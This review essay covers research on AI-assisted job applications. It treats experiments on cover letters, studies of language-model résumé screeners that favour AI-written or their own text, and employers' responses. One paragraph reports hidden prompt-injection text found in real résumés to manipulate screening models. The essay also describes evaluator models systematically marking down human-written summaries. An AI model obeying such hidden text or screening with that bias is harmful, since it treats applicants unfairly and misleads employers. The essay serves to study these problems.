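The paper's main result is that access to ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4 to 9%. The 4% figure is a rise in readers' uncertainty, calculated as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability they stated. In the model, this uncertainty equals average squared error, but only if readers know how reliable their own judgement is. These readers did not, since their uncertainty averaged 0.17 and their squared error about 0.30. Answering "50%" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25.

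The higher figure comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which heavily weights the difference between a nearly perfect answer and a fairly good one. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

In the raw counts from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, readers were confidently right about 22% of the texts and confidently wrong about 17% when applicants did not have ChatGPT. When applicants had it, the figures were 19% and 16%, so readers made fewer confident judgements, both right and wrong. The counts also imply that readers rated an expert's chance of being genuine 4.9 percentage points higher than a bluffer's without ChatGPT, and only 3.0 points higher with it. The gap shrank as expected, but chance alone could explain a change of this size.

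The experiment therefore gives good evidence that AI made readers less sure and weaker evidence that it made them less accurate. Uncertainty rose about three times as much for start-up pitches as for job applications. The rise for job applications alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but neither was the difference between the two settings.

Readers were willing to pay about $37 for a background check on the applicant or for market research on the business idea, and $2.10 to $2.40 more when ChatGPT had helped with the text, an increase of 6 to 9% depending on the measure. The question was hypothetical, and a background check may not have been what employers most wanted. In a follow-up survey of the original participants, about half of those with hiring experience chose an interview as the best extra source of information, and only 7% chose a background investigation.

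Two features of the design could have distorted the results. The ChatGPT version always came second, so part of the improvement may have come from writing a second draft. Readers also knew which texts had involved ChatGPT, while real employers usually have to guess and could make errors that this experiment leaves out.

### Writers from non-English-speaking countries

The researchers estimated the covariance by comparing ratings of the same person's texts with and without ChatGPT. Over the whole sample, it was −0.012 (p = 0.07). Expertise is coded as 0 or 1, and about half the texts came from experts, so its variance is about 0.25. Dividing the covariance by that variance shows that experts gained about 0.05 rating points less than non-experts.

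This small average combines two opposite results. Among writers from English-speaking countries, the covariance was −0.034, so experts gained about 0.14 points less than bluffers. Among other writers, it was +0.056, so experts gained about 0.22 points more. As the model predicts, the logarithmic measure of readers' errors rose by about 19% for the first group and fell by about 16% for the second.

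The proposed explanation is that people get good text from ChatGPT by asking follow-up questions and spotting mistakes, which is hard in a second language. Someone who has spent years in education will still know the English names of the software that schools use, and can steer the draft in a way that a bluffer with the same general English cannot. The researchers also had a language model compare the drafts, and found that experts from these countries were about four percentage points more likely than non-experts to change the subject of their pitch after using ChatGPT.

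This result needs replication because only 93 of the 343 writers came from non-English-speaking countries. The statistical tests account for each reader judging several texts, but not for the small number of writers. The gain in accuracy is also not statistically significant when measured by readers' uncertainty.

A different argument also suggests that AI could make second-language writers easier to judge. When a letter is clumsy, the reader cannot tell whether the writer lacks ability or just struggles with English. If the job needs little English, the clumsiness is noise, and a tool that fixes it helps most with the letters that the noise made hardest to judge. The model leaves out this effect because it assumes that the boost from AI is unrelated to the noise.

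Suppose half of the noise in the earlier example came from differences in English, and AI removed those differences and did nothing else. The variance of the noise would fall from 1 to 0.5, ρ² would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and the average error would drop from 0.50 to 0.33. Employers would choose better even if experts gained no more from the software than anyone else, and able people with poor English would no longer lose out because of their English.

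So far there is little sign that such tools close the gap between native English speakers and others. In the experiment, ChatGPT raised ratings by about 7% for writers from English-speaking countries and by only about 2% for the rest. The much larger study by Wiles (who earlier published as Emma van Inwegen), Munyikwa and Horton tested software that corrects spelling and grammar. More than 80% of its jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language. The software reduced their errors more than those of jobseekers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, but the chance of finding work rose by similar proportions, 8.4% and 7.35%. Without the software, jobseekers in those four countries found work about twice as often as the others. Reducing language errors can therefore leave most of the disadvantage in hiring, some of which probably has other causes.

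### Better cover letters, but no more interviews

The Tilburg study, *Labor market signals*, came closer to an ordinary job application than the Prolific study, whose participants were playing a role. In the spring of 2024, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They competed for prizes of up to €500, and recruiters could ask to contact the best candidates.

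The researchers randomly gave some students access to ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version, along with a ten-minute guide to writing prompts. The others watched a guide to LinkedIn and worked on computers that blocked language models. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each letter and CV, without knowing that anyone had used ChatGPT.

Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher overall, which is significant only at the 10% level. The clearest gains were in the introduction (0.25) and the closing (0.28). The gains in the sections on motivation (0.15) and experience (0.08) were not distinguishable from zero. Recruiters also saw no clear improvement in layout and clarity. ChatGPT cut the rate of grammatical errors by 39%, but it used longer words and made the letters harder to read.

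The recruiters' stated likelihood of inviting the student to an interview did not change detectably. It depended most on the motivation section and on clarity, so the researchers conclude that ChatGPT improved the parts that matter least, even though students asked it for content on their motivation in about seven out of ten conversations.

The explanation makes sense, since a model can write a good closing paragraph for almost anyone, but only the student can give a convincing reason for wanting to work at Philips. The statistical support for it is thin, however. With so few students, the data are consistent with ChatGPT cutting the odds of a likely interview by more than half or more than doubling them. The gain in the motivation section is also not clearly smaller than the gain in the introduction.

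Weaker letters improved more, by 0.32 standard deviations at the tenth percentile of quality and by less towards the top. If the quality of a letter reflects ability, improvement and ability have a negative covariance, which makes it harder for a reader to judge ability from the letter. But the study didn't measure the students' ability separately, so it can't show that recruiters judged them less accurately.

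### When recruiters know who used AI

In a second experiment, the Tilburg researchers asked 401 recruiters on Prolific, about two-thirds of them in the United Kingdom, to grade five of the letters each. They told some recruiters nothing about ChatGPT, told others that it had helped with some of the letters, and told the rest exactly which ones. Recruiters in the second group also had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

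Recruiters who knew which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help did not grade those letters lower. But they graded the best letters written without it about 0.25 standard deviations higher than did recruiters who knew only that ChatGPT had helped with some letters, and they were more likely to favour interviewing the applicants who wrote them.

The researchers interpret this as a reward for good human writing. Knowing that a person wrote the letters may instead have just removed the suspicion that ChatGPT did, because recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT graded these letters almost as highly as recruiters who knew a person had written them. That would fit the finding from Freelancer.com that employers came to give less credit even to letters written without the site's tool. Both interpretations are tentative, since the experiment used only twelve letters, and only two of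 the best ones came from students without ChatGPT.

Disclosure rules could in principle remove the suspicion. According to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a summary of the study, the European Union is discussing mandatory transparency about AI use in applications. But the recruiters in the experiment could be certain the labels were true. Employers who relied on applicants' own statements would have less reason to trust them, because anyone with a strong letter would gain by saying they wrote it alone.

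The Tilburg researchers also used a mathematical model to estimate how much output the labour market might lose to such confusion. In this model, the best workers belong in the best firms, AI improves weak letters most, and employers cannot see who used it. Employers therefore discount every letter good enough to have involved AI, and some people end up in the wrong firm. The loss peaks at 0.8% of total output, when about 80% of applicants use AI.

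If everyone uses AI, and it improves all letters of the same original quality by the same amount, employers can recover the lost information by working out what each letter would have been like without it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* the improvement differs between people, so universal use does not restore the information. This assumption seems more realistic, given how differently the software affected experts and bluffers from different countries.

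### Why correcting mistakes helped people find work

AI can make everyone's text look better without making readers any more or less accurate, because the average boost does not appear in the formula for the reader's error. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues therefore need not contradict the results above, even though their software helped more jobseekers find work and employers were no less satisfied.

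The tools also did different things. The earlier software marked errors in profiles of about 70 words and reduced the number of errors by 5%. Wiles and colleagues stress in the published version that their tool was "nongenerative", so jobseekers could not ask it for new text. The Tilburg students could ask ChatGPT for whole paragraphs. They wrote about 430 words each and made far fewer mistakes to begin with.

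Their proposed explanation assumes that an able worker who makes the effort can write a résumé that proves their ability, while a weak worker cannot, however hard they try. When writing gets easier, more of the able workers show what they can do, and nobody is misled. This assumption is reasonable for a spelling checker but much less so for ChatGPT, which can write a plausible account of experience that the applicant does not have. The bluffers in the 2023 experiment had to write such an account.

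Jobseekers in the earlier study also had to send a cover letter with each application. The software did not check these letters, so employers could still judge how well each applicant had responded to the job post. In 2021, employers also had little reason to suspect that software had contributed much to a well-written profile. Part of the advantage may have come at the expense of jobseekers without the tool, which the researchers say their experiment cannot measure. The advantage could shrink once everyone has the same help.

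The evidence that employers were satisfied is also less decisive than the size of the experiment suggests. The software raised the share of jobseekers who found work in their first month from about 3.1% to 3.3%. If it didn't prevent anyone from being hired, about one in fourteen of the hired workers in the group that received it owed their job to it. Even if these workers did badly, the group's average rating would barely move. According to the researchers' own simulation, they were unlikely to be a full standard deviation worse (2.4 points on a ten-point scale), but a difference half that size could have gone undetected. Among jobseekers who offered writing services, whose profiles are close to samples of their work, too few were hired to tell whether employers regretted their choice.

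## Résumés and other work judged by language models

The Prolific and Tilburg experiments used human readers, but employers increasingly use a language model for the first reading. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether such a screener treats a résumé differently when the same model helped to write it. They reported a very large bias against human-written text. Their data support this bias much better than the idea that each model favours its own text.

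### One résumé, two summaries

The researchers started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Real jobseekers in 24 occupations had written them before language models came into wide use. The researchers removed those without a usable summary, which left 2,245.

The summary at the top of a résumé is a paragraph, typically about 50 words, in which people describe their skills and aims. Each model received each résumé without its summary and wrote a new one of 30 to 80 words. The rest of the résumé, which listed jobs, education and skills, stayed the same.

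The nine models, all released by the end of 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B, and three versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger. It saw only the two summaries, in random order, without the rest of the résumé or a job post.

The researchers measured self-preference as a difference between two probabilities:

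bias = P(the model picks its own version) − P(the model picks the other version)

A model that picks its own summary in 75 of 100 pairs has a bias of 75% − 25% = 50%. Eight of the nine models had a positive bias, ranging from 26% to 98%. A model with a 98% bias picks its own summary in 99 of 100 pairs.

A gap like this could simply mean that the model writes better summaries. To hold quality equal, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts each choice from who wrote the summary and from measurable differences between the two texts, including length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The coefficient for authorship, β, gives the bias that would remain between two summaries that were alike in all these respects:

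bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds are about 10 to 1 that it would pick its own summary over the human one. It would pick its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%, and the gap between them is a bias of 82%. Six of the models had a bias between 67% and 82%. The smaller models had much less: 28% for Mistral 7B, 12% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and none for the smallest.

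Other write-ups often misstate the share of cases in which a model chose its own text. After the adjustment for quality, that share is about 83 to 91%, but *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* gives it as 67 to 82%, as does *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a news item from TRAILS, an AI institute at the University of Maryland.

The regression adjustment can only partly remove an advantage the models had. They wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, and the evaluator saw only the summaries. In one printed example, the human summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person mentions two languages, a degree, Microsoft Office and high customer satisfaction. A human recruiter who saw only these two summaries might well prefer the second. The regression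 accounts for how much a summary overlaps with the résumé, but not for whether the overlapping facts would interest an employer.

Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version, in which they told the models only to polish the human summary, without adding or removing any claims. The same six models still had a bias of 47 to 69%. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 49%, so extra facts may explain a good part of the original result, but better wording alone still produced a strong preference.

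A model might prefer its own summary because it is better written, so the researchers asked 18 people to compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama consistently chose their own summaries even when the readers thought the human-written ones were better. This is good evidence of bias, though it rests on three readers for each comparison, with 30 pairs each.

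### Own text or any AI text?

A model that prefers its own summary to a human one may prefer AI writing in general. GPT-4o might have liked DeepSeek's summaries just as much, but each model compared only its own summaries with the human ones. Testing whether a model favors its own writing in particular requires comparing its summaries with those of other models, which Xu and colleagues did with three models.

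| Evaluator | Rival author | Bias towards own summary | After adjusting for measurable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 5% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 2% | −3% (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | 2% (not significant) |

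GPT-4o and Llama both picked DeepSeek's summaries more often than their own. If all three models judged DeepSeek's summaries to be the best, that would explain much of the unadjusted pattern, and DeepSeek would seem biased only because it made the same judgement as the other two. After the adjustment, only DeepSeek still favoured its own text, and by far less than any of the larger models favoured AI text over human text. When the human readers' verdicts were used to measure quality, no model had a statistically significant bias, but the samples were too small to rule one out. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22% to 47%.

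The results were also mixed when the models only polished human summaries. GPT-4o favoured both other models' versions over its own, by 21% and 25%, while Llama favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 33%. It seems that large models from 2024 strongly preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, but that only some preferred their own to another model's.

If screening models rate AI-written text higher in general, an applicant can avoid the penalty by using any decent chatbot. If each model rates only its own text higher, applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses.

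### Simulated shortlists

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered the pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the evaluator. The evaluator then picked four of the ten entries. An unbiased evaluator would pick, on average, two human summaries and two AI ones.

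On average across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama, the AI entries were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade.

These figures describe an unusual pool of applicants, in which half use the same model as the employer and the other half use no AI. If every applicant used a chatbot, there would be no human-written summaries, and only the smaller and less consistent differences between models would remain. Using AI would no longer give an applicant an advantage, but anyone who chose to write their own summary would be at a disadvantage.

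The simulated screener also had to choose the candidates who best fitted "the role" without a job post or work histories, so the style of a short paragraph could decide the outcome. Real screening software usually compares the full résumé with a particular job, and some of it still matches keywords. The simulation shows that a preference for AI text can change a shortlist, but the 23 to 60% range is a poor estimate of how much that preference changes real shortlists.

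### Self-recognition and two remedies

Xu and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. They didn't measure this ability, but they cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. They also point out that larger models tend to be better at self-recognition, which would fit the weak bias of the small models.

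They tried two remedies based on this idea. The first was an instruction to judge only the quality of the content, and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written it. The second was a majority vote among the evaluator and the two small Llama models, which had little or no bias.

| Evaluator | Bias without a remedy | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
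| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction is free to add, but it worked well only for Llama. The vote worked for all three evaluators, but it probably made their choices less accurate. If the two small models voted at random, they would both vote against the main evaluator, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. That would halve its bias, but they would also overrule it when it was right. A screener that picks the better of two candidates 96% of the time would then do so only 73% of the time.

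*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés that differed in relevant qualifications, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96%. The small Llama models surely do better than chance, but Xu and colleagues measured only how much the panel's vote reduced bias, not whether the panel still chose good candidates. Employers should check that before using the panel.

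Later work gives mixed support to self-recognition as an explanation for self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether they had written each of the answers they were judging. Self-preference was stronger for answers that a model recognised as its own. But those answers may also be the most typical of the model's style, so the result doesn't show whether the bias comes from recognition or from a preference for that style.

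*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style as a factor by having models judge selections instead of written text. Self-preference was no longer significant after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. In a second experiment, labelling work as the judge's own or another's biased the judgements.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced their preference for their own answers, by about 8%. Hiding the author's identity would therefore do little to reduce this bias. The same is probably true of résumés, which don't say which chatbot wrote them.

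The simplest interpretation is that models respond mostly to style and tend to write in the style they favor. This would explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept most of their bias when instructed to ignore authorship, since a model can disregard who wrote a text and still favor its style.

### Tests on newer models

Since 2025, researchers have taken more care to separate bias from good judgement. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts and notes that in simple comparisons, a judge can appear to show favouritism when it is preferring better answers. It also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, so a screener might favour text from other models by the same company.

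Weak judgement can also look like favouritism. A model that gets a maths problem wrong will often miss the error when it judges its own answer, but it might miss another model's error just as easily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On one set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the eleven models still had a significant bias.

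*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared how each judge model ranked its own answer with how a panel of other models ranked it. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the panel did, so some self-preference persists in newer models, at least for medical answers.

The closest test for job applications is *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, by Pagan, Ebling and colleagues. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of those models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. They saw the job post and, in the most realistic condition, the candidate's CV together with the letter.

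In that condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average letter for the same candidate. The gap was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and almost zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this is agreement with the other evaluators, which also scored some of these writers above average. Subtracting each writer's average advantage across all nine evaluators leaves about 0.12 points for DeepSeek, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini. By comparison, evaluators scoring the CVs alone rated strong candidates 2.25 points above moderate ones.

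The most popular writer had an average advantage of 0.45 points when evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest advantage was 0.12 when they also saw the CV. This suggests that Xu and colleagues found such a large bias partly because their evaluators saw so little. It also suggests that always showing the screener the facts along with the prose would be an easy way to reduce the bias.

Small differences in score can change who makes the shortlist. In the worst case, all the strong candidates used a small, free Llama model on their own laptops, and all the moderate ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch pushed 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half, though a real pool would rarely divide so neatly. Even when everyone used the same model, random variation in scoring pushed out about 8% of the strong candidates, or two in 25.

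The researchers traced the preferences to features of the text. The evaluators most rewarded letters that were close in meaning to the job post, and rewarded readability much less. Once the analysis included such features, the identity of the model that wrote a letter explained almost nothing more about the preferences. This supports the explanation based on style. It also means that a model whose letters closely match the job post will do well with most screeners, regardless of who made the model.

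None of these letters came from a person, so the study can't show whether newer screeners still mark down human writing. Castleman and colleagues' test can't show this either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 generated its résumés, and the same model wrote both résumés in each pair. The test does provide a little evidence about self-preference, because neither model was reliably more accurate on résumés it had written, and Claude was slightly less accurate on its own.

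Their results also show that a bias of any kind would do most harm when candidates are closely matched. They built pairs in which one résumé had one, two or three extra relevant qualifications, and allowed the screener to decline to choose. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better candidate in 98 or 99% of pairs. With only one, they did so in 82 to 93%. Most of the failures were refusals to choose, which would send the case to a person if the employer allowed it. Software that must produce a ranking can't decline, so even a slight preference for a certain style could decide which of the closely matched candidates go through.

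The large bias against human-written résumés is well documented for models from 2024, but these studies don't repeat that comparison with newer models. Some tests still find that models favor their own writing over other models' writing, though the effect was small in the test closest to real hiring. It could be larger in practice if many employers used the same screener, because the same applicants would lose out each time.

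### Writing for a machine judge

A few applicants try to manipulate screening software with text that human readers can't see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such text in about 1% of roughly 197,000 real résumés. Many more people seem to change how they work and how they describe themselves in response to the software.

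In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Everyone knew the grader would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. Participants earned a dollar for each caption in the top 30% for its picture.

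| | Human judge expected | ChatGPT expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time and pasted in text twice as often, in many cases probably from chatbots. ChatGPT and graduate students each graded all the captions. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who had expected it as their grader, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher grades.

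The researchers claim that quality fell when captions of equal length are compared. Longer captions earned better grades, about one point more from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT for every 100 extra characters. The 22 extra characters in the captions written for ChatGPT should therefore have raised the students' average grade by about 0.22 points, but it rose by only 0.10. After adjusting for length, both the students and ChatGPT graded these captions lower, by 12 to 21% of a standard deviation.

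This is a reasonable way to show that people put less into each line. It doesn't show that the employer got worse captions overall, because people wrote more when they expected a machine to judge them, and the human graders valued the extra length. Pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, since the graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades. Quality may have been lower because a machine's approval means less to people. Those with a human judge said they would feel happier about a high score, rating this 4.41 out of five, compared with 4.09 among those with a machine judge.

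The pasting result is the most relevant to job applications. If applicants who expect a screener are more willing to let a chatbot write for them, screening software will make applications less informative. But these workers were writing captions and had no career at stake, so job applicants may behave differently. Employers may also accept some loss of quality because the savings are large. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67 plus a day of programming, while the three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

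*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 people. Those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

In one study, researchers advertised for an event planner on Upwork, a freelancing site, using two posts that differed only in whether they said an AI or a person would assess applicants. They asked the 278 applicants to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI post and 4.02 for the other. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign freelancers to the posts and the difference was only just statistically significant.

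The randomised studies are more convincing. In one, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a person to assess them and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Participants described themselves as more analytical for either assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI.

Like help from ChatGPT, such a shift distorts the ranking only if some people adjust more than others, and the effect did seem stronger among younger people. The researchers calculate that if an employer accepted only candidates scoring above 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure probably overstates the effect, because people rarely answer exactly the same way twice, so some would have crossed the threshold anyway.

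The shift also appeared when the stakes were real. In another study, people applied to join a research pool by ranking eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 18, an even mix, when the assessor was human and 16 when it was an algorithm.

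Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to a common belief that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities. That belief may well be wrong for language models, because the evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' test mainly favored letters that matched the job. Someone applying to be a carer or a teacher could therefore hurt their chances by playing down their ability to understand people.

Employers can't always avoid the problem by not telling applicants about AI assessment, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require them to disclose it. Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Having people first write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong worked better, and they then described themselves much as they did to a human assessor.

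## How employers have responded to AI-written applications

Employers turned to screening software partly because they receive far more applications than they did a few years ago. According to a widely quoted figure, applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a reprint of a June 2025 New York Times article, reports this figure and an average of 11,000 applications a minute. Four months later, a LinkedIn representative gave the same growth rate but only about 9,500 applications a minute (Caldwell, 2025, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say*). The two per-minute rates probably cover different periods, since the rate should not have fallen while applications were growing that fast. The 45% figure counts applications across the whole site, which rise whenever the site gains users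 or job posts, so it doesn't show how much competition each job attracted.

### Why applications have multiplied

Ashby, which sells recruiting software, reports that applications per hire have tripled since 2021, to more than 300. *The Hire Standard* (2026), from Greenhouse, another recruiting software company, puts the American average at 194, with 171 at the largest companies and 474 at the smallest. Each vendor uses data only from its own customers, which may be why the averages differ so much. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says most applicants are applying to the same famous companies (Royle, 2026, *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*).

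AI has made it easier to apply for jobs. Chait told Fortune (2026) that jobseekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies automatically to jobs on Greenhouse. But applications per hire also rise when employers hire fewer people. According to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, hiring is 30% below its 2021 level, recruiting teams are 14% smaller, and each recruiter handles 93% more applications. If these figures describe the same firms, a typical team receives about 1.66 times as many applications as in 2021 (0.86 × 1.93) and makes 0.70 times as many hires, so applications per hire are about 2.4 times their 2021 level. If hiring had held steady, they would be about 1.66 times that level.

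A weak job market probably explains part of that 66%, because people who don't find work keep applying. In the Associated Press' *Insider Q&A* in 2024, LinkedIn's product chief described a "very competitive job market" together with many more applications. One-click applying is another cause. Joveo, which also sells recruiting software, found that applications per job rose as much as ninefold between 2022 and 2025, and names Easy Apply buttons as one reason. *Linkedin data shows job competition surge across India* (Garnaik, 2026) reports that applications per open role on LinkedIn in India have more than doubled since early 2022. That comparison starts months before ChatGPT came out, so some of the growth may have had nothing to do with language models.

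Some job posts also attract applications without producing a hire. According to Axios (2026), Greenhouse estimates that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18 to 22% of the jobs posted in a typical quarter. AI has very likely added to the growth in applications, but none of these figures measures how much.

### What employers say in surveys

In November 2026, Greenhouse published a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Australia and three European countries. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 90% believe they have turned away real candidates because they suspected an application was fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they do so often.

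The 90% figure is the share of recruiters who think they have wrongly rejected an application as fake or AI-generated, not the share of applicants wrongly rejected. A recruiter who rejects 1,000 applications as fake and is right about 99% of them has still rejected ten real people, and could truthfully answer yes. Few recruiters ever find out which rejections were wrong. The question as reported also combines "fake" with "AI-generated", although an invented applicant is a very different problem from a real one who had help with a letter. A TechRadar headline nevertheless presented the recruiters' belief as fact by writing that they "admit" to the rejections (Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*).

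Greenhouse also has a product to sell. Chait proposes offering every applicant an interview with a voice AI, and *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Greenhouse's head of voice AI in support of the idea.

Survey answers about whether hiring tools reject qualified people vary widely with the question asked. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, found that only 19% of organisations using automation or AI in hiring said their tools had overlooked or screened out qualified people. Axios reported that 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not doing this. Employers seem much more likely to suspect mistakes than to report known ones, and none of these surveys measures how often mistakes happen.

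Robert Half, a staffing firm that makes money by finding and vetting workers for employers, surveyed the British market. The Global Recruiter's *Robert Half* (2026) reports that 67% of hiring managers said the need to screen for AI-generated material had lengthened hiring, and 48% of employers said such material was causing notable challenges. As reported, the first finding has the cause of the delay built into it, so managers only had to agree that AI was to blame. The length of the delay is not given.

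Hiring has slowed. An executive at the job site Indeed told Axios that filling a role takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. But Gem counts 33% more interviews per hire, which would slow hiring whether or not anyone spent time looking for AI text. Employers may be holding some of the extra interviews because of AI applications, and others because a weak job market lets them be choosy.

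### Ranking applications and rejecting AI text

It is unclear how many employers rank applications automatically. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that 25% of hiring managers used AI to screen applicants in 2025, while *Robots screening robots* (Stoller, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of companies do, without naming a source. Part of the gap could arise because a company counts as a user if any department has the software, even if most of its managers never use it.

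Ranking software lets employers consider more applications but adds less to what they know about each applicant. Jamie Kohn, a researcher at the advisory firm Gartner, told SHRM that a recruiter with 200 résumés scans for keywords and picks out a few. Software can go through all 200 for very little money. But it works from the same résumés as the recruiter, and Kohn said applicants now use AI to look like a better fit than they are. Applicants may also lose out if they describe relevant experience in unusual words, or if they write their own résumés and the software scores AI-written text higher.

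Employers who use such software may have legal duties to applicants. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and at least ten business days' notice to candidates. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to have software alone make important decisions about them. Where an exception applies, they can usually ask for a person to review the decision. The EU's AI Act also classifies AI used in hiring as high-risk, but lawmakers have been revising the dates when the related duties take effect.

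Some employers reject applications that sound like AI, but this is an unreliable way to identify applicants who used it. The recruiters in the Tilburg experiment could not tell which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and detection software also makes mistakes. Even accurate detection would not identify the people who made no effort, because most applicants now use some AI. In Robert Half's survey, only 10% of professionals said they used no AI in any part of an application, so an employer who rejected everyone who used it would reject nearly all applicants.

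Rejecting applications that seem AI-written costs an employer nothing up front, but it excludes good candidates who write in a formal or formulaic style and misses people who disguise their use of AI. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young jobseekers have started rewriting their CVs for fear of sounding like AI. This rewriting doesn't help the employer judge whether they can do the job.

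### Dropping the letter or asking for more

Employers who no longer learn much from cover letters can stop asking for them. This saves applicants and readers some time, but it doesn't replace the information the letters used to provide. It also makes applying even easier, so it may bring in more applications. It is most likely to hurt people whose résumés need explaining, such as career changers, people returning after a long break and newcomers with little to list.

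Kohn told SHRM that some companies with very efficient application processes are instead "adding friction" on purpose, through longer forms, more human screening and skills assessments. Completing a long form can show interest in the job, as writing a letter once did, but only as long as software can't do it. The small creative projects that some employers now request have the same problem if applicants complete them at home. Longer applications are also hardest on people with little free time and people who have to apply to many employers.

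### Interviews, tests and track records

Many employers have responded by adding interviews. Human Resources Director reports that 57% of recruiters in the Greenhouse survey had added another human interview because of the surge in applications, though the true share of all employers may be lower. For Britain and Ireland, Kitson reports that nine in ten employers had changed their process and that 49% of those had added an interview, which is about 44% of all employers.

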